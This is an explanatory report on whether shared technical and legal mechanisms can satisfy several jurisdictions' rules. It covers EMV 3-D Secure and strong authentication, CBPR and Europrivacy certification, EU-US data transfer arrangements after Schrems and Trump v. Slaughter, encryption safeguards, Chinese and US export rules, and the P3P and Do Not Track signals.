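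A merchant could satisfy both laws by asking every customer for two factors. Some customers abandon a purchase when they meet an extra step, however, so merchants prefer to ask only when the law or the risk calls for it. A protocol called EMV 3-D Secure lets them do this with one system. EMVCo, a company that the major card networks own together, maintains it. A payment goes through three steps:

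1. The merchant's software sends the issuing bank a message through the card network. It contains details of the purchase and the customer's device, the merchant's country, and a code for whether the merchant wants the bank to challenge the customer.
2. The bank judges the risk. It either accepts the customer without further checks or asks for more proof, such as approval in a banking app.
3. If the bank is satisfied, it returns a cryptographic value, which the merchant attaches to the payment request as evidence of the check.

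The code in the first message allows the protocol to work under different laws. One value means that a legal mandate requires a challenge. Another means that the merchant's side has already analysed the risk and wants to skip the challenge, and a third that it wants the bank to use an exemption for merchants the customer has listed as trusted. The last two correspond to exemptions in EU law, which also sets their limits. For example, a payment provider may skip two-factor authentication on a low-risk card payment of up to €100 only if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%. The maximum rate is 0.06% for payments up to €250 and 0.01% for payments up to €500. Requesting an exemption through the protocol does not make it lawful, and the issuing bank can refuse the request and challenge the customer.

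Cards from other regions need no separate system either. The first digits of a card number identify the issuing bank, and the message gives the merchant's country, so software can tell which payments cross the border of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If only one of the two banks is inside the area, the European Banking Authority expects that bank to make its best efforts to apply the rule, since a French bank, for example, cannot make an American shop send the authentication message.

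India faced the same limit. The Reserve Bank of India, its central bank, has long required a second authentication factor for domestic online card payments. Rules it issued in September 2025, most of which took effect in April 2026, require at least two factors for domestic digital payments. Unless the card is physically present, at least one factor must be unique to the transaction. For one-off online purchases abroad, the rules gave Indian banks until 1 October 2026 to be able to validate a payment when the foreign merchant or its bank requests authentication, but they do not require the merchant to request it. Indian issuers must also register their card number ranges with the card networks, so the regulator relies on the networks to extend its rule abroad.

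European data suggest that a legal duty to use strong authentication matters. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in August 2024 that the rate of card fraud was about ten times higher when the other party was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication. Payments across the EEA's outer border made up 28% of card fraud by value in the first half of 2023. Merchants outside the EEA could have used the same protocol, but many had no legal duty to do so. The lack of strong authentication probably does not explain the whole gap, because criminals may prefer foreign merchants for other reasons, such as weaker cooperation between police forces.

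## Can one privacy certificate satisfy the privacy laws of several countries?

Card networks have power over merchants, but no company has similar power over everyone who handles personal data, so a common privacy certificate has legal value only if governments accept it. Privacy laws often restrict sending personal data abroad because companies could otherwise avoid the law by moving their records to a country with weaker rules. A certificate could help an exporter show that the foreign recipient will protect the data.

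### Cross-Border Privacy Rules

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of governments around the Pacific, created the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) in 2011. The rules implement nine principles, such as telling people why a company collects their data and letting them correct mistakes. In 2022 the participating governments set up a separate body, the Global CBPR Forum, so that countries outside the region could join. The Forum's purpose, according to its *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Declaration*, is to promote interoperability between different approaches to privacy. The Forum launched its own certificates in June 2025.

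*Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR)*, a page from Japan's economy ministry (METI), lists ten members as of October 2025: Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, the United States and the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a business district with its own data protection law. Bermuda, Mauritius, Nigeria and the United Kingdom are associates, which can attend meetings but cannot vote.

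The *Global CBPR & Global PRP Systems Playbook* (2026) describes the system in detail. It comes from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, which funds it together with more than 85 member companies. According to the playbook, a company first fills in a questionnaire about its own privacy practices. An "accountability agent", a business, non-profit or public body that the Forum's members have approved as a certifier, checks the answers against the Forum's programme requirements and helps the company fix any gaps. If the company passes, it must publicly promise to follow the requirements, and it must renew its certificate every year.

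The certificate is for controllers, the companies that decide why and how to use personal data. They must meet 50 requirements, increasing to 57 on 1 April 2027. A shorter scheme, Privacy Recognition for Processors, is for companies that handle data on a controller's instructions. Its 18 requirements cover only security and accountability.

The Forum has no power to punish anyone. An agent can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and it must report a company to the authorities if the company fails to fix a possible violation of the law. Further enforcement depends on national law, so a government that wants its companies to be eligible must explain how one of its authorities could enforce the requirements. Most members rely on similar provisions in their privacy laws. The United States has no general privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission relies on the ban on deceptive business practices,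 which applies when a certified company breaks its public promise.

A company can apply only in the country where it is "primarily located", which in practice means where it has its headquarters. An American company can include its Brazilian subsidiary in its certificate if the subsidiary follows the same privacy policy. A Brazilian company cannot obtain a certificate because Brazil is not a member, but its American subsidiary could obtain one for its own operations.

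### Which laws accept the certificate

A CBPR certificate can satisfy a privacy law's rule on sending data abroad if that law accepts it for that purpose. The certificate does not replace any country's privacy law. CIPL explains that where national law is stricter than the programme requirements or differs from them, the company must follow both.

The Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026) lists Japan, Singapore, the DIFC and Bermuda as having recognised the new system for transfers in the year to April 2026. Singapore also recognised the certificate for processors. For example, a Singaporean shop that sends customer records to a marketing company in California must normally make sure that a contract or other legal obligation binds the company to protect the records to a comparable standard. If the company holds a certificate that covers the data, the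 shop can rely on that instead. The shop's own certificate would not help, because the rule concerns the recipient.

A government can join without recognising the certificate as a basis for transfers if it uses an accountability agent and shows that it could enforce the requirements. A government whose law does recognise the certificate can also join without an agent. Companies there can then send data to certified recipients abroad but cannot obtain certificates themselves. The United States does not generally require companies to have such proof before sending personal data abroad, so an American company gains mainly when it receives data from places such as Singapore and Japan.

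Few companies have signed up. The Forum launched its certificates with about 100 companies, covering more than 2,000 affiliated entities. The number of companies grew by 30% in the next nine months, to about 130, some fifteen years after APEC created the system. Japan, one of the system's strongest supporters, had four certified companies in June 2025. Lori Baker, a data protection official at the DIFC, recommends the system but acknowledges that only "a handful" of organisations have certified (*What makes the Global CBPR Forum an attractive data transfer framework*). One likely reason is that a company that also trades with Europe needs contracts or another European mechanism anyway, and can often use contracts elsewhere too.

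The DIFC has tried to make the certificate more useful. Its law requires certification for AI systems that process high-risk personal data for commercial purposes, and the DIFC adopted the CBPR framework for that certification. Baker hopes the two schemes will eventually accept each other's certificates, so that companies get more from one assessment.

### How the rules compare with European law

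The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers the European Economic Area (EEA) and also foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Companies can freely send personal data to a country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate. For most other transfers they need a safeguard, such as standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms written by the Commission. The GDPR also accepts approved certificates as a safeguard, but a CBPR certificate is not one of them.

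In 2024 the privacy regulators of the G7 countries compared CBPR with the EU's guidelines for certificates of this kind. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle data, published the result. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Comparative analysis of core elements of GDPR certification* (2024) found that both systems require security measures in proportion to risk, clear information for individuals and a procedure for complaints. It also found large differences:

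| Issue | EU certification for transfers | CBPR in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal remedies | People can complain to a European regulator and sue the recipient in a European court | Depend on each member's law |
| Supervision | The recipient must accept inspections by European regulators and follow their decisions | The authority where the company holds its certificate enforces the rules |
| Foreign governments' demands for data | The recipient must tell the exporter, review the demand and challenge it if necessary | The company must have a procedure, but can decide its content |
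| Law of the recipient's country | The companies must assess whether it undermines the certificate | No equivalent |
| Storage | Only as long as necessary | No time limit |
| Data breaches | The recipient must notify regulators, and individuals if the risk to them is high | No duty to notify either |
| Fully automated decisions | Allowed only with safeguards, such as review by a person | No equivalent |

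Suppose a certified company in Texas misuses the data of a customer in Lyon. Under the European model, she can complain to the French regulator and seek compensation from the company in a French court. Under CBPR, she would complain to the company, then to its accountability agent and finally to the Federal Trade Commission. Whether she could claim compensation would depend on American law.

The Forum has since narrowed some of the gaps. The requirements that take effect in April 2027 add safeguards for sensitive data and children's data, risk assessments, and procedures for telling people about breaches. None of the additions creates a right to sue or gives a foreign regulator power over a certified company. These protections would be harder to add, because the Forum works by consensus and leaves legal remedies to its members.

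### What a 72% match means

CIPL's *Mapping Updated Global CBPR and Global PRP Systems' Program Requirements* (April 2026) found that 72% of the updated CBPR requirements align with the GDPR. It classed the rest as "similar", meaning that a GDPR provision supports them implicitly or achieves the same result in another way. The aligned share was 76% for the processor scheme. CIPL concluded that the EU could join the system without significant obstacles to enforcement.

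For each CBPR requirement, CIPL asked whether a European regulator could use the GDPR to enforce it. The 72% is therefore a share of the CBPR requirements, and it does not show how much of the GDPR a certified company satisfies. A scheme that required only that companies keep personal data accurate would score 100% by this method, because the GDPR requires accuracy too. But a company that met that requirement could still break almost every other rule in the GDPR.

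The direction matters because two rules can match even when one is stricter. CBPR lets a company charge people for a copy of their data if the fee is not excessive, while the GDPR normally requires the copy to be free. A European regulator could stop an excessive fee, but a company that charged everyone a modest fee would meet the CBPR requirement and break European law. CBPR also requires a policy for disposing of data securely but does not say when to dispose of it. CIPL lists the GDPR's rule against keeping data longer than necessary among the provisions that match the CBPR security requirements, yet a certified company could dispose of old records securely after keeping them longer than the GDPR allows.

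A percentage also gives every requirement the same weight. A rule about the wording of a privacy notice counts as much as a rule about who can investigate the company. CIPL partly corrected for this by searching in the other direction for subjects that the GDPR covers and CBPR does not. It found five:

- the use of data without consent for a company's "legitimate interests", which the GDPR allows if people's own interests do not outweigh them;
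- the right to take one's data to another service;
- limits on automated decisions;
- the duty to build data protection into systems from the start;
- the GDPR's rules on onward transfers, in which a recipient passes the data to someone else.

The last gap is that the GDPR is stricter about transfers abroad. It requires a specific legal basis for each one, while CBPR companies must take reasonable steps to ensure that the next recipient protects the data.

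CIPL also examined 82 factors in the EU's guidelines on approving certificates. More than 80% were aligned or similar and 6% were different. It classed most of the rest as not relevant, including the duty to assess the laws of the recipient's country, reasoning that the Forum's members have already agreed on a common certificate. But that duty is central to the European rules. Two arrangements for sending data to the United States collapsed largely because of American surveillance law, which a private company's certificate cannot change.

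CIPL, whose member companies would benefit if Europe accepted CBPR, recommends in its report that the EU become an associate of the Forum. Its comparison still gives a plausible answer to whether European regulators could enforce the requirements if the EU joined, although CIPL adds that local experts would need to check. Whether the EU should accept the certificate for transfers is a separate question, which the EU would not decide by counting matches. When the European Commission approved Japan's protection in 2019, it explained that a foreign system need not copy European rules point by point but must deliver the required protection as a whole, including supervision and enforcement.

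### Why ISO/IEC 27701 does not count

Companies around the world can be certified to ISO/IEC 27701, an international standard first published in 2019 that sets out how an organisation should manage personal data. The certificate is not a GDPR certificate, even though the standard includes a table that matches its clauses to articles of the GDPR.

An ISO/IEC 27701 certificate does not count as certification under the GDPR, mainly because the two cover different things. ISO/IEC 27701 is a management system standard, so the auditor checks how the organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects mistakes. Article 42 of the GDPR provides for certification of "processing operations", meaning particular things that an organisation does with data. A GDPR certifier assessing a hospital's online booking service, for example, must check whether it meets criteria based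 on the regulation, such as collecting only the data it needs. The hospital could have a sound management system and still run a service that breaks the law.

The difference also affects who can issue the certificate. Certifiers of management systems usually work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, but Article 43 of the GDPR requires national accreditation bodies to accredit certifiers under ISO/IEC 17065, which covers products, processes and services, and under extra requirements from the data protection regulator. A regulator can also accredit certifiers itself. In either case, a European or national authority must have approved the certification criteria, and none has approved ISO/IEC 27701 alone.

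The second edition, published in October 2025, removed the requirement that a company also have a certified security management system under ISO/IEC 27001. This makes a privacy certificate easier to obtain, but the new edition is still a management system standard, so the problem remains. A company can reuse its policies and records as evidence when it applies for a GDPR certificate, but the GDPR certifier must reach its own conclusion.

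### Europrivacy opens to companies outside Europe

Europrivacy is a certification scheme designed for the GDPR and run by the European Center for Certification and Privacy in Luxembourg. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EEA's data protection regulators, approved it in 2022 for companies in Europe. In April 2026 the board extended it in two ways.

One decision allows companies outside the EEA to certify activities to which the GDPR already applies. An American retailer that sells to customers in Spain could use the certificate to show that it handles their data as the GDPR requires. The other decision covers recipients outside the GDPR's reach, such as an Indian company that analyses data for a German manufacturer. The manufacturer can now rely on the Indian company's certificate as the safeguard for the transfer. Luxembourg's data protection regulator,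 which submitted both proposals, describes them as the first approved certification instruments of this kind for organisations outside the EEA (CNPD, *International data transfers*, 2026).

The certificate is not enough by itself. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 15/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026), the Indian company must also sign a binding contract with the German one before any data moves. The contract requires the Indian company to accept inspections by European regulators, obey their decisions and those of European courts, and let the people whose data is transferred enforce the rules against it. If it loses the certificate, it must return or delete the data.

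The certifier also has to consider Indian law. Before the audit begins, the company must show that its country's laws and practices would not prevent it from meeting the criteria. If it cannot, the application ends. The scheme can thus exclude a careful company because of what its government may do, a risk the company may be unable to remove.

A company must be certified before the transfer, so the auditor may have to test its systems with invented data or data that the GDPR does not cover. Once real transfers begin, the auditor checks the relevant criteria again at the next regular audit. The scheme also requires every applicant to appoint a data protection officer, while the GDPR requires only some organisations to do so. It excludes arrangements in which two or more companies decide together how to use the data.

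Sébastien Ziegler, who chairs Europrivacy's board of experts, expects the certificate to reduce risk and due diligence substantially for everyone involved (Ziegler, in *GDPR certification goes global, simplifying data transfers and compliance*). A recipient with many European customers could benefit, because one audit would serve them all. But each exporter must still check that the certificate is valid, that an accredited body issued it and that it covers the particular transfer, and each needs its own contract with the recipient. A company with only one European customer may find it cheaper to sign the standard contractual clauses, which do not require an outside audit.

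### Interoperability, or the export of one law?

Europrivacy makes European law easier to satisfy from abroad, but it does not produce legal interoperability, because only European authorities have agreed to accept the certificate. India's regulator, for example, need not accept it as proof of anything. The certificate's criteria come from the GDPR, and the "competent" authorities it refers to are all in the EEA. The recipient's national law matters chiefly as a possible obstacle to compliance.

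In that sense the scheme extends one law, the GDPR, to other countries. The EU can argue in its defense that the data came from Europe, the foreign company chose to apply, and India's parliament can still pass whatever laws it likes. The certificate may also help a company comply elsewhere, since a practice that meets the GDPR will often meet a milder law too. Europrivacy's owner also has a sister scheme, Interprivacy, for use worldwide (Europrivacy's *Major Change in International Data Transfers* (2026)). A company assessed for both by one auditor might avoid some duplicate work, but each government would still decide how much legal weight to give the Interprivacy certificate.

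CBPR comes closer to interoperability. Japan and Singapore have different privacy laws, but both accept its certificate for data transfers, partly because it sets only a common minimum and each country keeps its own rules on everything else. Stricter requirements would give regulators more reason to rely on the certificate, but some current members might then be unable to enforce it under their own laws.

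### The condition on data sent to Japan

Japan is connected to both the EU and CBPR systems because it has an adequacy decision from the European Commission and belongs to the Forum. The Commission granted the decision in January 2019, after Japan's privacy regulator adopted Supplementary Rules for data arriving from the EU. The Commission later said the rules were meant to bridge relevant differences between Japan's privacy law and the GDPR, for example by strengthening the protection of sensitive data.

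One of these rules concerns onward transfers from Japan to other countries, and the Commission's decision explicitly interprets it as ruling out CBPR. In the passage reproduced in Proteus-Cyber's *Restrictions on onward transfers*, the Commission finds that CBPR does not create a binding arrangement between the Japanese exporter and the foreign recipient. It also finds that CBPR's protection is "clearly of a lower level" than that of Japanese law combined with the Supplementary Rules.

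Suppose a retailer in Osaka stores two sets of customer records, one collected in Japan and the other sent by its French subsidiary. It wants a company in Oregon with a CBPR certificate to analyse both. The retailer can rely on the certificate to send the Japanese records, but it needs another basis to send the French ones, such as the customers' informed consent or a contract that binds the Oregon company to equivalent protection. The retailer therefore has to keep track of where each record came from.

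Japan could accept this condition without leaving CBPR or changing how it treats data collected at home, and the EU did not have to accept CBPR. The burden fell on companies, which must either separate their data or apply the stricter rule to all of it.

The new CBPR requirements may weaken the Commission's objection about the level of protection, which concerned the older APEC version. They do not resolve the objection about a binding arrangement, because a company makes its CBPR promises to the public and its accountability agent. The Oregon company could also sign a contract with the retailer, as Europrivacy requires its certificate holders to do. But that contract would then be the legal basis for the transfer, and the retailer would need it with or without a CBPR certificate.

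## Why have arrangements for sending personal data from Europe to the United States kept failing?

The European Commission has never issued an adequacy decision for the United States as a whole. Since 2000 it has instead approved three arrangements covering only American organisations that promise to follow a set of privacy principles. The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. The third, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, remains in force while the Court considers an appeal.

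All three arrangements required much the same of companies. A company publishes its promise and renews its registration with the US Department of Commerce every year, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that promise, as it does for CBPR certificates. The Court's objections concerned American intelligence agencies, which had made no such promise.

### Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield

The Commission approved Safe Harbour in July 2000. Its seven principles required companies, for example, to tell people why they collected data and to let them see it. The principles made an exception for national security and law enforcement, and a company had to obey American law if it conflicted with a principle.

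In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency obtained data from large internet companies, including Facebook. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, asked the Irish data protection regulator to stop Facebook's Irish company from sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had already approved Safe Harbour, and an Irish court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

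The Court ruled for Schrems in October 2015, in *Schrems I*. It held that "adequate" protection must be essentially equivalent to the protection inside the EU, and that the Commission had approved the principles without establishing whether American law limited the government's access. It also held that a law violates the essence of the right to private life if it gives authorities general access to the content of communications, and the essence of the right to judicial protection if it gives people no legal remedy.

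Privacy Shield followed in July 2016, with stricter duties for companies and written American assurances about surveillance. It also created an Ombudsperson, a State Department official, to handle Europeans' complaints about the intelligence agencies. The Court annulled Privacy Shield in July 2020, in *Schrems II*, largely because of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a special court approved the government's procedures under Section 702 for up to a year at a time. The government could then target foreigners abroad without a court order for each one, and direct communications companies to help.

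The Court found that neither Section 702 nor Executive Order 12333, which governs much US spying abroad, limited surveillance to what was strictly necessary. Neither gave Europeans rights they could enforce in court. The Ombudsperson did not make up for this, because the office belonged to the executive and nothing showed that it could bind the intelligence agencies.

### Why better company promises could not help

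Suppose an American email provider had followed every Privacy Shield principle and hired an auditor to check it each month. If the government had served it with a Section 702 directive for the messages of a customer in Vienna, the provider would have had to hand them over, and it could not have created a court to hear the customer's complaint. The auditor could still have truthfully reported full compliance. A stricter standard or a better certificate would have described the company more accurately, but it would not have changed the US law that the Court was judging.

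The American government could not easily supply the missing court either. Christakis, Propp and Swire explain in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that American federal courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury. Someone who suspects secret surveillance often cannot show one, yet EU law requires that they have a remedy.

### The Data Privacy Framework

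President Biden tried to address the Court's objections with Executive Order 14086 of October 2022. It limits electronic surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes. A European can complain through a national regulator to a civil liberties official in the American intelligence service, and then ask the new Data Protection Review Court to review the result. The complainant never learns whether any surveillance took place, and is told only that either the review found no violation or the court ordered a remedy.

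The review court is part of the executive branch. A Justice Department regulation requires the court's judges to come from outside government, protects them from day-to-day supervision and allows their removal only for reasons such as misconduct. The Commission accepted these guarantees and approved the Data Privacy Framework in July 2023.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the approval. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected both arguments in September 2025. It looked at the substance of the judges' protections without requiring that a statute create them, and it accepted judicial review after bulk collection in place of prior approval. The court assessed the decision on the law and facts of July 2023, however,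 so its ruling does not settle the effect of later changes in Washington. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had not yet ruled when *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported on the case on 19 November 2026. More than 3,700 organisations were then taking part in the framework.

### What has happened to the American watchdogs

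According to *The Impact of Trump v. Slaughter on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, an analysis by the law firm Neal Gerber Eisenberg, the Commission's approval relied heavily on the independence of three American bodies: the FTC, the review court, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a small agency that checks on intelligence programmes.

The PCLOB lost members first, when the White House dismissed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten in January 2025. Both sued, and a district judge ruled the dismissals unlawful in May. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling because it thought the government would probably win. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* records that the appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided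 a case about the FTC. The 2026 news on PCLOB's *Events and Press* names only one board member, Beth Williams. The board's staff still publishes reports, and in July Williams met the responsible EU commissioner to discuss the board's role in the framework.

That role includes a yearly check on the review court. Fortune (2025) called this check a central pillar of the deal, which would collapse if the board were paralysed. But the executive order only encourages the board to do the check, so an almost empty board does not breach the order, though it leaves the Commission without independent evidence that the complaints system works.

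On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. A month later Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), wrote to the EU commissioner, pointing out that the 2023 approval expressly mentions the FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal and asking the Commission to assess the consequences (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems's campaign group, noyb, went further and called on the Commission to withdraw its approval.

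Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Commerce Department, said at the conference Duball covered that he saw no practical effect, since the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. His answer addressed the FTC's power to act, but Talus had asked about independence, which EU treaty law requires of data protection authorities and which an agency with ample powers can still lack. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the matter was under "ongoing assessment" and that the problem concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than surveillance.

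Whether the ruling also undermines the review court is more contested. noyb regards the court as an executive body whose independence rests on an order that the president can change at any time. Christakis and colleagues, who had proposed a similar design before the court existed, reply that *Slaughter* stops Congress from restricting the president but does not stop the executive from binding itself by regulation. The government must follow such a regulation while it is in force and must go through a public procedure to repeal it. They add that the Supreme Court expressly left open the position of judges outside the ordinary courts. Their argument about what *Slaughter* decided is the stronger one, but noyb's concern remains because a future administration could still change the rules. The Court of Justice must decide whether independence on those terms is enough.

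Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Surveillance continues because the special court reportedly approved another year of it in March, and existing orders remain valid until they expire. Once they do, the Congressional Research Service explains, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. This would remove one of the features the Court of Justice objected to, although spying under Executive Order 12333 would continue. The lapse may not last. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported on 20 November that two senior Democrats were pushing to restore the power before the new Congress sits.

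### Standard contractual clauses

Companies outside the framework mostly use standard contractual clauses, and many inside it sign them too. Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes using both as a "belts and braces" approach. The current clauses date from 2021, and the parties may not change them. The recipient promises to protect the data and accept supervision by a European regulator, and the people whose data it receives can enforce most of these promises themselves.

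*Schrems II* upheld the clauses but, because a contract does not bind a foreign government, required the exporter to assess before sending anything whether law and practice in the recipient's country would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises. If they would, the exporter must add safeguards that solve the problem or stop the transfer. Europrivacy has a similar test. The clauses also require the recipient to notify the exporter of government demands where it legally can, and to contest those it has reason to think unlawful.

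Meta, Facebook's owner, used these clauses after the Court annulled Privacy Shield. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers, finding that the clauses and Meta's extra safeguards had not made up for the defects in American law. Two months later, before Meta had to stop, the Data Privacy Framework gave it a new legal basis for the transfers.

Executive Order 14086 protects European data in the United States whichever legal basis the exporter uses. Christakis and colleagues argue that companies could therefore continue under the clauses if the Court of Justice annulled the framework only because of the FTC, since the clauses do not depend on FTC supervision. White reports in *After Slaughter* that Maneesha Mithal, a former FTC privacy official now at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, also expects the clauses to survive. Her firm is more cautious,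 advising that exporters may have to consider the FTC's reduced independence in their assessments. A ruling against the review court would be far more serious, because exporters using the clauses rely on it too.

### When encryption is enough

The EDPB's recommendations of June 2021 explain which extra safeguards can make a transfer lawful when the destination's surveillance law falls short. Contract terms and internal policies will rarely suffice alone, because the authorities are not bound by them. Encryption can suffice if:

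- the exporter encrypts the data before sending it;
- the method can withstand the foreign government's code-breakers for as long as the data must stay secret;
- the software works correctly and the exporter maintains it;
- only the exporter, or someone it trusts in Europe or in a country with adequate protection, controls the keys.

The EDPB also accepts some transfers of data after the exporter has removed identifying details, provided that only the exporter can restore them and the authorities could not identify anyone by combining the data with what they already hold. It could think of no effective technical measure if the recipient must read the data unencrypted and the authorities have excessive powers that apply to it in practice.

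A Dutch furniture maker that backs up its files with an American cloud provider can encrypt them on its own computers in Rotterdam before uploading them, and keep the key there. If an American agency orders the provider to hand over the backups, the provider can comply, but the agency cannot read them. Both companies have then met their legal duties, the furniture maker under European law and the provider under American law. The provider can still see the account name and the time and size of each upload. It cannot search the files, or recover them if the furniture maker loses the key.

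The company then asks the same provider to run its payroll. The provider's software has to read salaries, bank details, tax numbers and sick leave to calculate each payment. Encrypting the records in storage and in transit protects them from thieves, but the provider must decrypt them to do the work. American authorities could still demand the data if the payroll moved to the provider's data centre in Frankfurt, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, covers data that an American provider controls wherever it is stored.

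For now the company may still use the service. It can rely on the framework if the provider's registration covers employee data, or on the standard clauses together with the safeguards in the 2022 executive order. If the Court of Justice found those safeguards inadequate, the company would have to stop using the service unless it could show that the surveillance laws do not in practice apply to this provider or this kind of data. It could calculate the payroll in Rotterdam and keep only the encrypted results with the American provider, but it would then be using the provider just for storage.

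### China and the United States restrict exports too

China also has a standard contract for sending personal data abroad, in force since June 2023. Companies must file it and a risk assessment with the provincial internet regulator, while European companies sign their clauses without filing anything. Under rules from March 2024, a company generally needs the contract or an approved certificate once it has sent non-sensitive personal data on 100,000 people abroad in a year. Above one million people, it must instead pass a security assessment by the national regulator. It must also pass that assessment to send sensitive data on 10,000 people, or any amount of "important data", a category tied to national security and the economy.

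The American rule, in force since April 2025, is concerned more with security than privacy. Under it, the Justice Department restricts deals that give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or people and companies tied to them, access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. The threshold is 100 people for genomic data, 10,000 for health or financial data and 100,000 for combinations of ordinary identifiers. The rule bans selling them such data but allows some other deals, such as hiring a supplier, if the American company meets federal security requirements.

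| | EU standard clauses | Chinese rules | US rule of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Any personal data | Important data, and personal data above yearly thresholds | Bulk sensitive data about Americans, and some data related to the government |
| Government's part before a transfer | None | Receives the contract or carries out the assessment | Bans some deals and sets conditions for others |
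| Encrypted data | Can be lawful to send if the key stays in Europe | No general exemption | Still covered, but encryption can help meet the conditions |

A German carmaker with a subsidiary in Shanghai can use the European clauses for data going to China and the Chinese contract for data coming back. This usually works because each contract governs one direction. Neither government accepts the other's contract in place of its own. A company that encrypted all its data to satisfy European regulators would still have to check the Chinese and American thresholds.

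### TikTok and the limits of a technical answer

In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, €530 million. Of this, €485 million was for unlawful transfers to China and €45 million for failing to explain them properly to users. TikTok had relied on standard contractual clauses for the transfers. Its staff in China could open European users' data remotely, which counts as a transfer under European law even if the data is stored elsewhere. In its assessment, TikTok had identified Chinese laws on terrorism and espionage that differed materially from European standards, but the regulator found that the company had not shown how its safeguards dealt with them.

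The regulator gave TikTok six months to comply or suspend the transfers, and TikTok said it would appeal. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok had told the regulator that it did not store European data in China, but in April 2025 it disclosed that it had found some there.

The encrypted backup would not have helped TikTok's engineers, who needed to read the data to do their jobs. TikTok could have denied them access and given the work to staff in Europe. Encrypting the backup and moving the work both avoid the conflict because nobody within the foreign government's reach holds readable data. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, could extend this protection to some services such as payroll, though it is still much slower than ordinary computing. None of these methods changes what an intelligence agency may demand or gives anyone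 a court to complain to. A company that needs people or software abroad to read the data still depends on governments and judges to settle those points.

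## Can one machine-readable signal carry different legal meanings in different places?

A machine-readable signal is a short piece of data that software sends automatically, such as a browser's notice that its user objects to tracking. Each country or state can decide what the recipient must do about it. Sending a signal involves a much smaller promise than a contract or certificate for data transfers, which promises a level of protection and fails if a foreign government can override it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, has worked on three such privacy signals, and the first two failed.

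### P3P and Do Not Track

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which W3C recommended in 2002, let a website publish its privacy policy in a form that browsers could read. A site could also attach a compact version to each cookie, the small file that sites use to recognise returning visitors. The compact version was a row of short codes, such as OUR, which meant that only the site and its agents received the data. Microsoft's Internet Explorer compared the codes with the user's settings and accepted or blocked the cookie.

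Internet Explorer ignored any code it did not know, so a site could send meaningless codes and still have its cookie accepted. Cranor (2002), a computer scientist who helped design P3P, objected in January 2002 to a proposed extra code that in effect meant "just kidding". Google later sent a compact policy that was an English sentence explaining that it was not a P3P policy. Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176. Some were typing mistakes, but thousands of sites had copied the same invalid policy to get around Internet Explorer's blocking.

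No law required sites to publish a P3P policy, and a false one might have counted as deception under American consumer law, so a cautious company had reason to publish none. Policies were also hard to write, and browsers supported them unevenly (Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues, 2025, *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*).

Under Do Not Track, which dates from 2009, the browser sent every site a 1 if the user objected to tracking and a 0 if the user allowed it. Firefox added the setting in January 2011, and Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome had followed by November 2012, according to LWN, a technology news site.

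In September 2011 W3C formed a group whose tasks included agreeing on what a site should do when it received a Do Not Track signal. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, proposed that companies stop keeping the addresses of the pages a person visited but continue to record presumed interests, such as travel. The group rejected this in July 2013 (Perkins Coie, *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track*, 2013), and the Alliance left two months later. Advertisers also objected that Microsoft had switched the signal on by default, so it no longer showed what the user wanted.

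W3C closed its Do Not Track working group in January 2019. By then, California required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by disclosing that it ignored the signal. Zimmeck and colleagues know of only one court that has enforced it, in a German case against LinkedIn.

### One bit, several duties

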